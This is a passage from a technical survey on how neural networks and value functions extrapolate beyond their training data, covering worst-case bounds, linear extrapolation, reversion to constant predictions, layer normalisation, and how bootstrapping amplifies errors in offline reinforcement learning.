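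A small eluder dimension is strong evidence that a class of functions extrapolates well. Dong and colleagues describe the requirement as, in essence, that any model that fits the past must also predict any future input accurately. Russo and Van Roy prove that, along any sequence of inputs, the functions compatible with the data can disagree by more than ε only a limited number of times, and that this limit is proportional to the eluder dimension. This doesn't bound the error in a given state, because the next state may be one where they disagree. Even a linear value function has no error bound in some states. If a robot moved at the same speed throughout training, the data don't determine the weight on speed, and the prediction at a higher speed could be anything.

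A low average error can coexist with a very large eluder dimension. In an example from Russo and Van Roy, one of n actions gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. If n is 1,000, a learner that always predicts 0 has an average error of 0.001, but it is wrong about the only action that gives a reward. The class of possible reward functions has a VC dimension of 1, which makes it about as simple as possible by the usual measure in supervised learning, but its eluder dimension is 1,000.

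Many guarantees for exploring agents depend on the eluder dimension, D. They limit regret, the total reward lost compared with the best policy, to roughly √(D·T) after T rounds of learning. *Conservative Dual Policy Optimization for Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, 2022) shows that for ReLU networks, D is at least of order T^(d−1) at a tolerance of 1/T. When d is 2 or more, the regret bound grows at least as fast as T, so it doesn't rule out an agent that never improves.

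The difficulty comes from the flat half of the ReLU, where an input gives almost no information about the weights. If a single neuron's activation rises everywhere with a slope between μ and 1, the eluder dimension is at most of order d/μ², again with a logarithmic factor. A leaky ReLU meets this condition because it keeps a small slope for negative inputs. But the bound fails when a second layer is added, because two leaky ReLUs can add up to an ordinary one.

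Dong and colleagues use another measure, the sequential Rademacher complexity, which stays polynomial for two-layer networks with bounded weights. It is smaller because the learner only has to predict well on the inputs it later encounters, and may stay wrong about an excellent action that it never tries. They therefore guarantee only that the learner finds an action that is nearly the best in its neighbourhood, which may not be the best overall.

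### When the form of the target is known

All these lower bounds concern the hardest function in a class. Berner and colleagues show that every learning method fails on at least one network, but they leave open whether such failures are typical. Their theorem, which covers only ReLU networks, rules out a guarantee based on samples and architecture alone. It doesn't predict that a given trained network will be wrong in a given state. Training tends to produce functions that are far from arbitrary.

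Knowing something about the true function can restore a guarantee. Suppose the training values at 0, 1 and 2 are 0, 1 and 4, and we know that the true function is quadratic. Then it is x², and the value at the query is 16. The value function in a control problem is quadratic if the next state is a linear function of state and action, the cost is quadratic and the policy is linear. With four state variables it has 15 coefficients, so exact values in 15 suitably placed states determine it everywhere the linear model holds.

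A few examples can determine a function everywhere even if it isn't smooth. A parity function takes d inputs that are each 1 or −1 and multiplies a fixed subset of them. Changing one input in the subset flips the output, so the nearest seen input is a poor guide. Yet Li and colleagues show that the eluder dimension of this class is at most d. With 20 inputs, 20 well-chosen examples determine a parity function's output for all of the roughly one million input combinations.

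Adcock and colleagues prove a more general result for holomorphic functions. Such a function equals a convergent power series around every point, including for complex inputs. If it is zero throughout some small region, it is zero everywhere, so two holomorphic functions can't differ by a tent or a ReLU. Each training input is uniform between −1 and 1, and the test inputs lie between −ω and ω. If the function is smooth enough, the worst-case error over the larger box falls like m^(1−1/p), where m is the number of samples, apart from logarithmic factors and noise. Here p is between 0 and 1, and a smaller p requires a smoother function. At p = 1/2, ten times the data gives roughly a tenth of the error.

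How far this reaches depends on the function. Let S stand for its total roughness over all inputs, as a fraction of what the theorem's definition of smoothness allows. One of the conditions is

S · (ζ^(2/p−1) − 1) < 1, where ζ = ω + √(ω² − 1).

At p = 1/2, widening the box by 10% requires S to be below 0.36, and doubling it requires S to be below 0.02. If the function is much smoother in some inputs than in others, the box can extend further along the smoother inputs.

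The guarantee also holds for a family of tanh networks constructed in the proof to approximate polynomials. Berner and colleagues had pointed out that fitting a polynomial and then writing it as a network fixes most of the weights in advance, so the method has little in common with ordinary deep learning. In experiments closer to practice, an ordinary network learned a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing, and a Fourier neural operator learned to solve the equations of fluid flow. For both, the error under large shifts kept falling with more data, though more slowly than the error on the training distribution. These errors were averages over the test distributions, not worst cases.

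Much of this may not carry over to value functions, because holomorphic functions have no kinks or jumps. An optimal value function often has a kink where the best action changes, and physical contact can add jumps.

Any assumption about how the function behaves outside the training data also has to come from somewhere other than that data. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) trained two otherwise identical networks on sin x for x between −π and π. One received x as its input and the other received sin x and cos x. Both had an error of 0.3% inside the interval. Between π and 3π, the error was 155.9% for the first network and 0.3% for the second. This is a demonstration and not a realistic test, since one of the second network's inputs is the answer. The sine and cosine inputs also encode the assumption that the function repeats, which can be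 wrong. A certain ninth-degree polynomial stays within 1.1% of sin x on the training interval. If that polynomial had been the true function, the second network's error outside the interval would have been 99.8%.

With noisy data, two such candidates can be impossible to tell apart reliably. Suppose they have a root-mean-square difference of 0.01 on the training interval, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, and there are 100 samples. Aguilar and colleagues prove that for any test, including cross-validation, at least one of the two candidates has at most a 60% chance of being recognised when it is the true one. With 10,000 samples the limit rises to 99%, but other pairs of candidates are closer together and so harder to distinguish.

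A little data from just outside the interval can be more useful than extra data from inside it. If the gap between the two candidates grows by at least 0.1 per unit of distance beyond the boundary, then their average difference over a strip 0.17 wide is at least as large as it was inside the interval. Samples from that strip can settle the choice between these two candidates, but they can't exclude every alternative. In the example with training inputs 0, 1 and 2, a further sample at 2.5 would still not detect the unit c·max(0, x − 3).

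## What do trained networks predict far from their training data?

Researchers have found two patterns in what trained networks predict far from their training data. Some predictions continue in a straight line beyond the data, and others drift towards a constant close to the average training target. The worst-case theorems allow almost any output in an unseen state, but gradient descent is more likely to find some of the functions that fit the data than others. Neither pattern gives an error bound for a value function, but both help to predict whether its estimates will be too high or too low.

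### Straight lines beyond the data

The output of a ReLU network is made of flat pieces that meet at kinks. With a single input, there are finitely many kinks, so the output is a straight line beyond the last one. The last kink could be far from the data, but Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that in trained networks the line usually begins close to the edge of the data.

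Their proof covers two-layer networks in the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime. In this idealisation the network is infinitely wide, starts from suitably scaled random weights, and learns by gradient descent in infinitesimally small steps. Averaged over the random starts, the trained network's prediction at x is then a weighted sum over the training inputs xᵢ:

f(x) = Σ cᵢ K(x, xᵢ).

The kernel K(x, xᵢ) measures how strongly a training step at xᵢ changes the output at x, and the training targets determine the coefficients cᵢ. For a ReLU network, K grows roughly in proportion to the length of x once x is large, and so does the sum Σ cᵢK(x, xᵢ).

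Xu and colleagues prove that along any direction from the origin, the slope of the prediction approaches a constant, and at distance t it differs from that constant by at most order 1/t. They also trained ordinary networks of various depths and widths. Outside the training data, straight lines fitted the predictions along each direction with an R² above 0.99.

Suppose a cart's true value is −x², where x is its position relative to the middle of the track, and the training data cover positions from −1 to 1. At x = 1 the value is −1 and the slope is −2. A network that fits the data and continues at this slope predicts −1 − 2(x − 1), which is −19 at x = 10, while the true value is −100. The error at any x above 1 is (x − 1)², which is 0.25 at x = 1.5 and 81 at x = 10.

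The straight line correctly gives lower values to positions further out in this case, but in other cases it can slope the wrong way. If a robot earned more reward the faster it drove in training, the line predicts still more reward at speeds where the robot would tip over.

When the true function is linear, a straight line is the right continuation, and Xu and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network in the NTK regime converges to the true function everywhere as the data grow, provided the data cover every direction from the origin. With d input dimensions, 2d examples are enough if they consist of d perpendicular input vectors and their negatives. A linear model without a constant term would need only the first d, but a ReLU network can bend at the origin, so it also needs the negatives.

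In the experiments, the error was much larger when one input never varied in training, or when some inputs took values of only one sign. A log from a robot that only turned right would have this problem. Networks also failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root targets, even when the training data covered all directions.

### Other activation functions

Far from their training data, ReLU networks diverge to plus or minus infinity and tanh networks approach a constant, an earlier result that Belcak and Wattenhofer (2022) report in *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks*. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) proves that tanh and sigmoid networks with a single input approach a constant. As the input x grows, every first-layer unit either stays constant or saturates at its limit. The next layer then receives nearly constant inputs, and the same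 happens in each later layer. The network's output therefore approaches its limit exponentially fast as x grows.

Outside its training range, a network's output can level off far from any target value in the data. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) trained a sigmoid network on x² for x between −3 and 3, where the target never exceeds 9. The output levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

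They also tested GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in transformers. A single GELU unit is nearly flat far out on one side and nearly straight on the other. Units with positive input weights are active on the right and those with negative input weights on the left. A network usually contains both, so its output usually doesn't level off on either side. In a network with 64 hidden units trained on x², 34 had positive input weights and 30 had negative ones, and the output grew without limit on both sides. At x = 200 and x = −200 it was about 1,100 and 1,180, compared with a true value of 40,000. Of 15 such networks with different widths and random starts, 14 grew on both sides. In the remaining one, every input weight was positive, so its left side levelled off.

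A different activation function can improve extrapolation if it matches the target function. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, two-layer networks whose units square their input extrapolated well on quadratic targets, but four-layer networks with the same units did not, because each further layer introduces higher powers of the input.

### Which representations extrapolate

Rocha and colleagues turn these cases into a general criterion. They argue that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if its representation has the same structure as the process that generated the data. Under this condition, which they call representability, a ReLU network can extrapolate only piecewise linear functions. Their second condition, observability, requires the data to determine which of the representable functions is correct. A ReLU network can extrapolate |x| almost perfectly if the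 training range includes the kink at 0. A network trained on three teeth of a fifty-tooth sawtooth can't extrapolate to the other 47, although it could represent them all.

For the cart, a ReLU network with input x fails the first condition no matter what data it is trained on. A linear model with x² as an input feature meets both conditions.

Meeting both conditions doesn't ensure success, because training also has to find the right function. Other researchers had proposed "snake" units, which compute x + sin²(ax), for extrapolating periodic signals. Belcak and Wattenhofer trained a single snake unit on data from another with a = 1, starting a at values between 0.7 and 1.3. The unit could represent the target exactly, but in most runs training settled on a wrong value of a close to the starting value.

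The criterion also tests whether a network is exact, not how large its error is. A network that fails it can still be accurate close to the data, as the straight line was at x = 1.5. For the very smooth functions in Adcock and colleagues' theorem, an approximate fit can become accurate beyond the training range as data accumulate. The claim that only exact representations generalise is therefore too strong if a small error counts as generalising. It is more convincing far from the data, where a slightly wrong functional form can produce large errors.

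One way to supply the right structure is especially relevant to values. The shortest distance from a node v of a graph to a goal satisfies

d(v) = min over neighbours u of [d(u) + length of the edge from v to u].

This is a Bellman equation without discounting, in which each edge's length is a cost. Xu and colleagues argue that a graph neural network, which passes information along the edges of a graph, can extrapolate here if its architecture includes the minimum, because the trained parts then only have to learn the addition, which is linear. With suitable architecture, inputs and training data, such networks predicted well on graphs with unseen sizes, structures and edge lengths. But the network receives the new graph as input, including where every step leads, which an agent in an unseen state often doesn't know.

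### Drifting towards a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that as image or text inputs became less like the training data, networks' predictions moved towards the optimal constant solution, which is the best guess for a model that ignores its input. This is the average training target under squared error, or the frequency of each class in the training data for a classifier.

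The experiments covered eight datasets, with shifts that included noise, blur, drawings in place of photographs, and medical images of patients from other countries. A simple classifier, trained to tell the new inputs from the training inputs, measured the size of each shift. The more easily it did so, the closer the networks' predictions were, on average, to the best constant. Shrinking outputs alone can't explain this pattern, because networks that predicted a variance along with each value gave larger variances for unfamiliar inputs.

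Their explanation starts with a single layer, which multiplies its input features by a weight matrix and adds a constant, the bias. Training inputs mostly produce features that point in the few directions to which the matrix responds. For example, a layer that responds only to the first of two features has a large output for (3, 0) but outputs only the bias for (0, 3). Unfamiliar inputs produce features that fit these directions less well, so the signal weakens from layer to layer until the biases largely determine the output. Kang and colleagues measured the features and found that those from unfamiliar inputs do shrink in the later layers. They also computed what the last layers would output if the signal were zero, and found that it was close to the best constant.

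Their theory supports part of this account. In deep ReLU networks trained on a two-class problem, gradient descent tends towards weight matrices that respond almost entirely to one direction, so features with little component in that direction shrink almost to zero. But the final bias depends only on the training examples nearest the boundary between the classes. It matches the best constant prediction only if those examples have about the same mix of labels as the full data.

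Kang and colleagues also report two exceptions. In the first, they altered images of handwritten digits with an adversarial method, which changes pixels in the direction that most increases the network's error. The altered images were further from the training data, yet the predictions moved away from the constant and the features grew. The second was a network that estimated age from photographs of faces. Blur moved its predictions towards the constant, but random bright and dark pixels moved them away, towards higher ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

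An agent that searches many actions for the highest predicted value selects inputs by their effect on the network's output, as an adversary does, so it may find inputs for which the features grow.

More recently, *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) derived a constant prediction far from the data for a different kind of model, the tabular foundation model. This is a transformer that receives a table of labelled examples together with the query. When queries are so far from the examples that the model attends almost equally to every example, they all receive the same prediction. The model's accuracy on these queries is then the share for which that prediction is correct.

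### How both patterns can hold

The two findings concern different changes to the input. Xu and colleagues increase an input's length without limit while keeping its direction fixed. Kang and colleagues mostly change the pattern in an image, and the pixel values stay within their usual range.

A network can show both patterns at once. Suppose it computes 5 + 2x₁ from two inputs, and in training x₁ was spread evenly between −1 and 1 while x₂ was always 0. The average training target is 5. At (10, 0) the network outputs 25, which continues the line. At (0, 10) it outputs 5, the best constant. The prediction is linear in both directions, but in the second its slope is zero. (A trained network would behave like this only if its weights on x₂ began near zero or shrank during training, since the data don't constrain them.)

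*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) suggests that the number of input variables also matters. When there are very many, the kernel of a ReLU network is roughly constant for input vectors of moderate length, most of which lie outside the training data. The growth would then appear only at greater lengths.

Rocha and colleagues emphasise the architecture instead. A classifier's class probabilities can't grow without limit, and normalisation layers keep the signal inside a network bounded, so they restrict their claim about divergence to networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation. These bounds can't be the whole explanation, because Kang and colleagues also found shrinking features in networks without normalisation.

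When a value network takes a few physical quantities as input, its predictions are more likely to follow a straight line once a position or speed goes beyond its training range. For a network that takes camera images as input, a differently decorated building is closer to the shifts that Kang and colleagues studied. A much brighter lamp is harder to classify because it raises all the pixel values together.

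### What reversion would mean for values

Kang and colleagues didn't test value functions, so applying their finding to values is an inference. Suppose the agent sees the cart through a camera, the training positions are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the prediction reverts fully to the average training value, which is −1/3. The two patterns then give:

| Position x | True value | Straight line | Constant |
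|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −2.25 | −2 | −0.33 |
| 2 | −4 | −3 | −0.33 |
| 10 | −100 | −19 | −0.33 |

The constant is too high at all of these positions. It is also higher than the value at the edge of the data, which is −1, so an agent that could move to either x = 1 or x = 10 would choose x = 10. With the straight line, it would correctly choose x = 1. Rocha and colleagues consider reversion the more dangerous failure in some respects, because a plausible value in the middle of the range arouses less suspicion. A check for predictions outside the range of training values would flag −19 but not −0.33.

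The closest test by Kang and colleagues used a network that predicted immediate rewards. The agent could assign an image to one of ten classes, for a reward of 1 if correct and −4 if wrong, or abstain for a reward of 0. Choosing a class at random is right a tenth of the time, so the average reward for each class is 0.1 − 3.6 = −3.5. As the images got noisier, the predicted rewards approached −3.5 for every class and stayed near 0 for abstaining. The agent therefore abstained more often and outperformed an ordinary classifier, which almost never abstained, by a growing margin.

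Reversion led to caution there because the cautious action had the highest average reward, which may not be true of other data. In a driving log, for instance, careful drivers speed up when the road is clear and brake when something is wrong, so the average return may be higher after speeding up than after braking. A network that reverts to these averages would then favour speeding up in an unfamiliar scene. Kang and colleagues leave Q-learning and other multi-step problems to future work.

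A later experiment with a learned Q-function is consistent with reversion but doesn't establish it. *State Combinatorial Generalization In Decision Making With Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) compared the Q-function's predictions for familiar states in a simulated roundabout with those for states that contained unseen combinations of objects. The predicted values were similar, which the paper presents as a sign of memorisation. The predictions for the unseen combinations might have moved towards a typical training value, but the network might also have responded to these combinations as it did to familiar ones.

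### What layer normalisation does

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's outputs from each output, then divides by their standard deviation. Multiplying all the outputs by ten leaves the result unchanged, so a very large input no longer produces a very large signal in later layers.

Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, used this to limit the size of Q-values. Suppose the last hidden layer applies normalisation and then ReLU, and the output is a weighted sum of the results with weights w. Normalised features have length at most √n, and ReLU can't increase it, so

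|Q(s, a)| ≤ √n · ‖w‖

for every state and action, seen or not. (Ball and colleagues print the limit as ‖w‖, which is correct if the normalised features have length at most 1.) With 256 units and ‖w‖ = 1, the limit is 16, which is vacuous if no true value exceeds 10. It is still useful for keeping training stable, and *WOMBET* (2026) relies on it for that purpose.

Ziomek and colleagues extend the analysis from a single network's weights to the outcome of training. They prove that in the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, networks with ReLU or similar activation functions and no layer normalisation can make predictions that grow without limit after training on some datasets. With one normalisation layer anywhere in the network, the average prediction over random initialisations is bounded for every training set. This bound also holds for GELU.

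The reason is that normalisation keeps K(x, x) below some constant C for every x. The standard argument for such kernels then limits the prediction to

√(C·m/λ) · (largest training target in absolute value),

where m is the number of training examples and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of kernel values between them. (The formula that Ziomek and colleagues print grows only with the square root of the largest target. That can't hold in general, because doubling every target doubles every prediction.) With C = 1, λ = 0.01 and 10,000 examples, the limit is 1,000 times the largest target. Very similar training examples make λ smaller and the bound looser still.

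The guarantee also depends on how training proceeds. Ziomek and colleagues show that even a network with layer normalisation can have weights that fit the data perfectly and give arbitrarily large predictions elsewhere. This agrees with the earlier examples of units whose effects don't show up in predictions on the training data.

They also trained small networks on a sine, a straight line and a parabola. Without layer normalisation, the predictions continued the trend at the edge of the data. With it, they soon levelled off, so only the networks without it continued the straight line correctly. Levelling off would also cause errors in the cart's predicted value. A prediction that levelled off at −3 would be off by 97 at x = 10, compared with 81 for the straight-line prediction.

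Levelling off helps when the trend at the edge of the training data is misleading. Ziomek and colleagues also trained networks on proteins with a small surface area and tested them on larger ones. Layer normalisation raised R² on the larger proteins from 0.31 to 0.50 and made little difference on small ones. Normalised networks also did better at estimating age from faces of ethnic groups absent from the training data. These results are averages, and Ziomek and colleagues point out that a bounded prediction can still be wrong.

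An agent can still choose bad actions when the size of its Q-values is bounded. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) trained Q-functions on four robot-control datasets in which actions averaged 62% to 84% of the maximum size. The actions with the highest predicted values averaged 94% to 99% of the maximum, where there were few data. This happened with and without layer normalisation, even though normalisation limited the predictions.

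The paper's remedy combines layer normalisation with larger rewards and an added training target. Scaling up the rewards forces the network to separate nearby inputs more sharply, so raising the value of a familiar action has less effect on unfamiliar ones. The added target assigns the lowest possible value to actions far outside the range that the robot can perform, which lowers the predictions for actions beyond the data. This works for impossible actions because the agent never needs their true values. But the agent may enter an unseen state, and a low target there would be wrong if the state is good.

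## How does learning values from other value estimates enlarge errors?

A wrong value in one unseen state can also distort the values of states with plenty of data. This happens through bootstrapping, where the training target for a state includes the estimated value of the next state. If that estimate is wrong, even a perfect fit to the target copies the error.

### How one wrong value spreads

Q-learning trains its estimate Q(s, a) towards the target

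r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward and s′ is the next state. Suppose the corridor log contains steps in both directions from B and from C, but no step from A. The agent has seen that a step left from B leads to A, but it has no data on what follows. Its network happens to output 2 for stepping left from A, where the true value is 0, and something lower for stepping right.

With γ = 0.9, the target for stepping left from B is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Once the network has fitted this, the target for stepping left from C is 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62, which is more than the 1 for stepping right into R. The target for stepping right from B therefore rises from 0.9 to 0.9 × 1.62 = 1.458. After that, every estimate with data matches its target and training stops.

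| Action | In the log? | True optimal value | Learned value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left from A | no | 0 | 2 |
| Left from B | yes | 0.729 | 1.8 |
| Right from B | yes | 0.9 | 1.458 |
| Left from C | yes | 0.81 | 1.62 |
| Right from C | yes | 1 | 1 |

The training error is zero, but three of the four values with data are wrong. An agent that follows the highest value walks left from C to L and never gets the reward.

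*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) shows that tabular Q-learning on a fixed log finds the optimal values of a different task, in which transition probabilities match their frequencies in the log. Any action missing from the log ends the episode and gives a reward equal to its initial value in the table. If that value is 2 for stepping left from A, walking left is the best plan in the altered corridor. The difference between a policy's values in the two tasks follows the same kind of identity as the task-shift error, so it depends only on mismatches between the tasks along the policy's path. In a task without randomness, this difference is zero for a policy that uses only logged transitions.

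When values are stored in a table, a single error shrinks by the factor γ at each step back. At γ = 0.9, an error of 2 becomes 1.8, then 1.62. Errors can shrink slowly, and at γ = 0.99, 37% of the error is left after 100 steps. New errors also add up. If every update misses its target by up to δ, the total error can reach δ/(1−γ), which is 1 for δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99.

### Why the maximum selects overestimates

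The error in the corridor spread because it was positive. If the network had output −2 for stepping left from A and the correct 0.81 for stepping right, the maximum would have been 0.81 and no other value would have changed.

Taking a maximum turns errors that average zero into overestimates. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently too high or too low by 1 with equal probability. The larger estimate is 1 with probability 3/4 and −1 otherwise, so it averages 0.5. With ten actions, the average is 0.998. Bootstrapping then compounds the overestimate. If every state has two such actions and each update brings new random errors, the average overestimate b satisfies b = γ(b + 0.5). At γ = 0.9, b is 4.5.

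An agent that can still explore tends to correct these errors, because it tries the overestimated action and observes the outcome. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has only a fixed log, so the overestimate stays.

Fujimoto and colleagues named this problem extrapolation error and demonstrated it on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They used DDPG, then a leading method, which trains one network to estimate values and another to choose actions with high estimates. In each of three experiments, one DDPG agent collected data and a second learned from that data without acting. In the first experiment, the collecting agent took a million steps with strong random exploration. In the second, both agents learned from the same data as the first agent collected it. In the third, the data came from a million steps by a trained expert.

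The second agent did much worse than the first in all three experiments, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. The result with shared data is the most surprising, since both agents used the same algorithm on the same transitions, and only the first agent's choices affected the data. With expert data, the second agent soon preferred actions that the expert would not have taken, because the network extrapolated higher values for them.

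The following year, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found a similar pattern on Atari games, where existing offline methods did worse than the policy that collected the data. Later methods keep the agent close to logged actions or use deliberately pessimistic values, so these results illustrate the problem but don't show how well current offline methods perform.

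### How well the data must cover the policy

The theory measures missing data with a ratio. Let ν(s, a) be the probability that some policy is in state s and takes action a at some particular step, and let μ(s, a) be the share of that pair in the data distribution. The concentrability coefficient C is the largest value of

ν(s, a) / μ(s, a)

over all states, actions, steps and policies. If a policy spends 40% of its time in a state that makes up 0.1% of the data, C is at least 400.

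The mean squared error under the policy is at most C times the mean squared error under the data, so the root-mean-square error grows by a factor of at most √C. The earlier example with 1,000 states had an error of 5 in one state and 0.01 in the others. Its root-mean-square error is 0.158 on the data and 3.16 for the policy that spends 40% of its time in the bad state. That is 20 times as large, which is the maximum increase when C is 400.

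*Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Jiang, 2019) uses C to bound the error of fitted Q-iteration. Each round of this method uses the current function to compute the Q-learning target for every logged transition, then fits a new function to those targets by least squares. Deep Q-learning with a slowly updated target network is a similar method.

The Bellman update of a function is the average value of its targets, taken over the possible next states. Let e be the largest root-mean-square difference, over the data distribution, between a round's fitted function and the Bellman update of the previous one. With rewards between 0 and 1, the error after k rounds, averaged over the states and actions that any policy visits at a given step, is at most

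√C · e/(1−γ) + γᵏ/(1−γ).

Each round adds its own fitting error and passes on at most γ times the error of the previous round. The factor √C converts the fitting error from the data distribution to the policy's distribution. The second term is the error remaining from the starting function. An agent that acts on the fitted values loses at most 2/(1−γ) times this bound.

For C = 400, γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, the value error after many rounds is at most 20 out of a possible 100. The bound on the agent's loss is 4,000, which is vacuous because the loss cannot exceed 100. This bound drops below 100 only if e is under 0.00025.

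If a policy can reach a state that has zero probability under the data distribution, the ratio's denominator is zero, so C is infinite and there is no bound. A blue corridor that no policy can reach doesn't make C infinite, but the bound doesn't apply there, because it covers only states that some policy visits. The result does help with a state that is in the distribution but happens to be missing from the log. Such a state counts towards the average error, which Chen and Jiang can bound from the number of samples, but its own error may be far above the average.

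Sometimes no choice of data keeps C small. A tree with two actions per step and 20 steps has about a million endpoints, and for each one some policy reaches it with certainty. At least one endpoint must have no more than a millionth of the data, so C is at least about a million. C can stay much smaller even when the agent observes a huge number of different images. Chen and Jiang show that if an agent's images depend only on which of 100 grid cells it is in, and it has 4 actions, some data distribution has C of at most 400, however many different images each cell produces.

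### When errors grow at every step

Errors shrink by a factor of γ per step when values are stored in a table, but they can grow when values come from a fitted function. Suppose the estimated value is θx, where x is the only feature of a state. The log contains only transitions from a state with x = 1 to a state with x = 2, and all rewards are zero, so the correct θ is 0. Fitted Q-iteration sets the new θ to γ · 2θ, which multiplies it by 1.8 each round when γ = 0.9. A starting value of 0.1 grows to about 36 after ten rounds.

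More varied data would fix this case, but not every case. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, prove a lower bound for tasks that last H steps, without discounting. For every policy, the true values at each step are exactly a weighted sum of d known features, and the feature vectors have length at most 1. The data cover all d directions equally, which is the best possible coverage. Any method still needs on the order of (d/2)^H samples to estimate a policy's value to within a fixed error with 90% probability. For d = 10 and H = 20, that is 5²⁰, or about 10¹⁴ samples.

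The construction for d = 10 has five ordinary states and one special state at each step. In an ordinary state, the first action leads to the next special state, and the second leads to the next copy of the same ordinary state. Both actions in a special state lead to the next special state. The log includes both actions in every ordinary state but no transitions that start in a special state.

The feature vectors of the ten ordinary state–action pairs are perpendicular to each other. The special state's feature vector is the sum of the five that belong to the first action, divided by √5 to keep its length at 1. Its value is therefore the sum of those five pairs' values divided by √5. Because the five values are equal, the special state's value is √5, or about 2.24, times each of them.

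Taking the first action in an ordinary state pays nothing and leads to the next special state, so it is worth exactly as much as that state. Going back one step therefore multiplies the value by √5, and 20 steps multiply it by 5¹⁰, or about 10 million. (Rewards in the special states account for the increase, but the log doesn't contain them.)

At the last step, the ordinary states give a random reward of 1 or −1. The policy's value from the first special state is 0 if these rewards average 0, and 1 if they average about one ten-millionth. All other logged rewards are zero, so the agent has to tell these two averages apart from the last-step rewards alone, which takes about 10¹⁴ samples.

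With H = 1, the problem is ordinary supervised learning. Least squares on n samples finds the weights to within roughly √(d/n), so its predictions are off by about that much in every state, including the special state that has no data. With d = 10 and n = 100,000, this error is 0.01. Linear extrapolation works over one step because the features determine the unseen value. Over many steps, each prediction in an unseen state becomes the target for the step before. If the five ordinary values share an error of 0.001, the error exceeds 1 after nine steps back.

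The lower bound holds for every method, including those that don't bootstrap, because the log lacks the necessary information. An agent that could run policies in the environment would need only a polynomial number of samples to find a good policy.

Chen, Scherrer and Bartlett (2021), in *Infinite-Horizon Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, prove a similar result for discounted tasks. When dγ² is above 1, the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with d. If the coverage in every direction is γ² times the best possible, even infinite data may not be enough. In their example of the second case, every logged state gives zero reward and leads to a state whose features are 1/γ times as large. The Bellman equation for each logged state is then γθ = γθ, which holds for any weight θ.

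### Why good coverage and a correct function class are not enough

In Wang, Foster and Kakade's construction, C is infinite because policies reach special states that have no data. Chen and Jiang had conjectured that offline learning can fail even when C is small and realizability holds, meaning that the true value function belongs to the class that the agent fits. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved this conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In their example, C is at most 16, and the agent knows that the true value function is one of only two candidates.

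The agent first chooses between two actions. One leads to a state that pays about 3/8 at every later step. The other leads to a random member of a hidden group of intermediate states, and from there to a state that pays either 1 or 0 at every later step. The two candidates correspond to two versions of the task:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states in the hidden group | 1/2 | 1/4 |
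| Chance of the state that pays 1, from the group | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Better first action | first | second |

The data cover all the intermediate states evenly, including those outside the group, which no policy can reach. In both versions, an eighth of the logged transitions from intermediate states lead to the state with reward 1, since 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/4 × 1/2. The states outside the group lead either to the state with reward 0 or to a third final state, whose reward differs between the versions but isn't in the log. Foster and colleagues chose the probabilities so that the shares of transitions leading to these two states also match between the versions.

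A learner could identify the version only from repeated visits to the same intermediate state, and repeats are rare when there are many states. Foster and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states. The problem would be easy with data from the reachable states alone, so the extra coverage causes the difficulty. They also prove a somewhat weaker result for data from actual policies, so the problem isn't limited to logs with unreachable states.

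### Closure under Bellman updates

The usual way to restore a guarantee is to assume Bellman completeness, which means that the Bellman update of every function in the class is also in the class. Each round of fitted Q-iteration is then an ordinary regression problem whose correct answer is in the class. Under this assumption, Chen and Jiang prove that the number of samples needed is proportional to C and to the logarithm of the number of functions in the class, and otherwise depends only on the desired accuracy and the horizon.

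The example with the special states satisfies realizability but not completeness. Suppose the current estimate for the next special state is v. The update assigns v to the first action in each ordinary state, and v plus a fixed reward to the special state. The result is a weighted sum of the features only if the special state's new value is √5 times v, which is true only when v is already correct.

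For linear values of a fixed policy, completeness gives a worst-case bound. *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation* (Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues, 2021) shows that if completeness holds and the data cover all feature directions, fitted Q-iteration reaches any chosen accuracy with a polynomial number of samples. This accuracy holds for every state and action, including states with no data, because an exact update averages over next states and so can't increase the largest error, and completeness lets the fitted function reproduce that update everywhere.

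Completeness is hard to guarantee for a neural network. Enlarging a class of functions can only help realizability, but it can break completeness. The class that contains only the true optimal values is complete, because updating them changes nothing. If one wrong function is added, the class usually also needs that function's update, the update of that result, and so on, to stay complete. Chen and Jiang prove that the class of functions that take a single value on each group of states is complete exactly when the states within each group are bisimilar.

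Other assumptions can replace completeness. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (Zhan, Huang and colleagues, 2022) uses a second class of functions for the ratio between a good policy's visits and the data. If both this ratio and a suitable value function belong to their classes, the data only have to cover that one policy. The example of Foster and colleagues doesn't contradict this, because in that example a class containing every possible ratio would have to be very large. The agent still needs to know a suitable class in advance.

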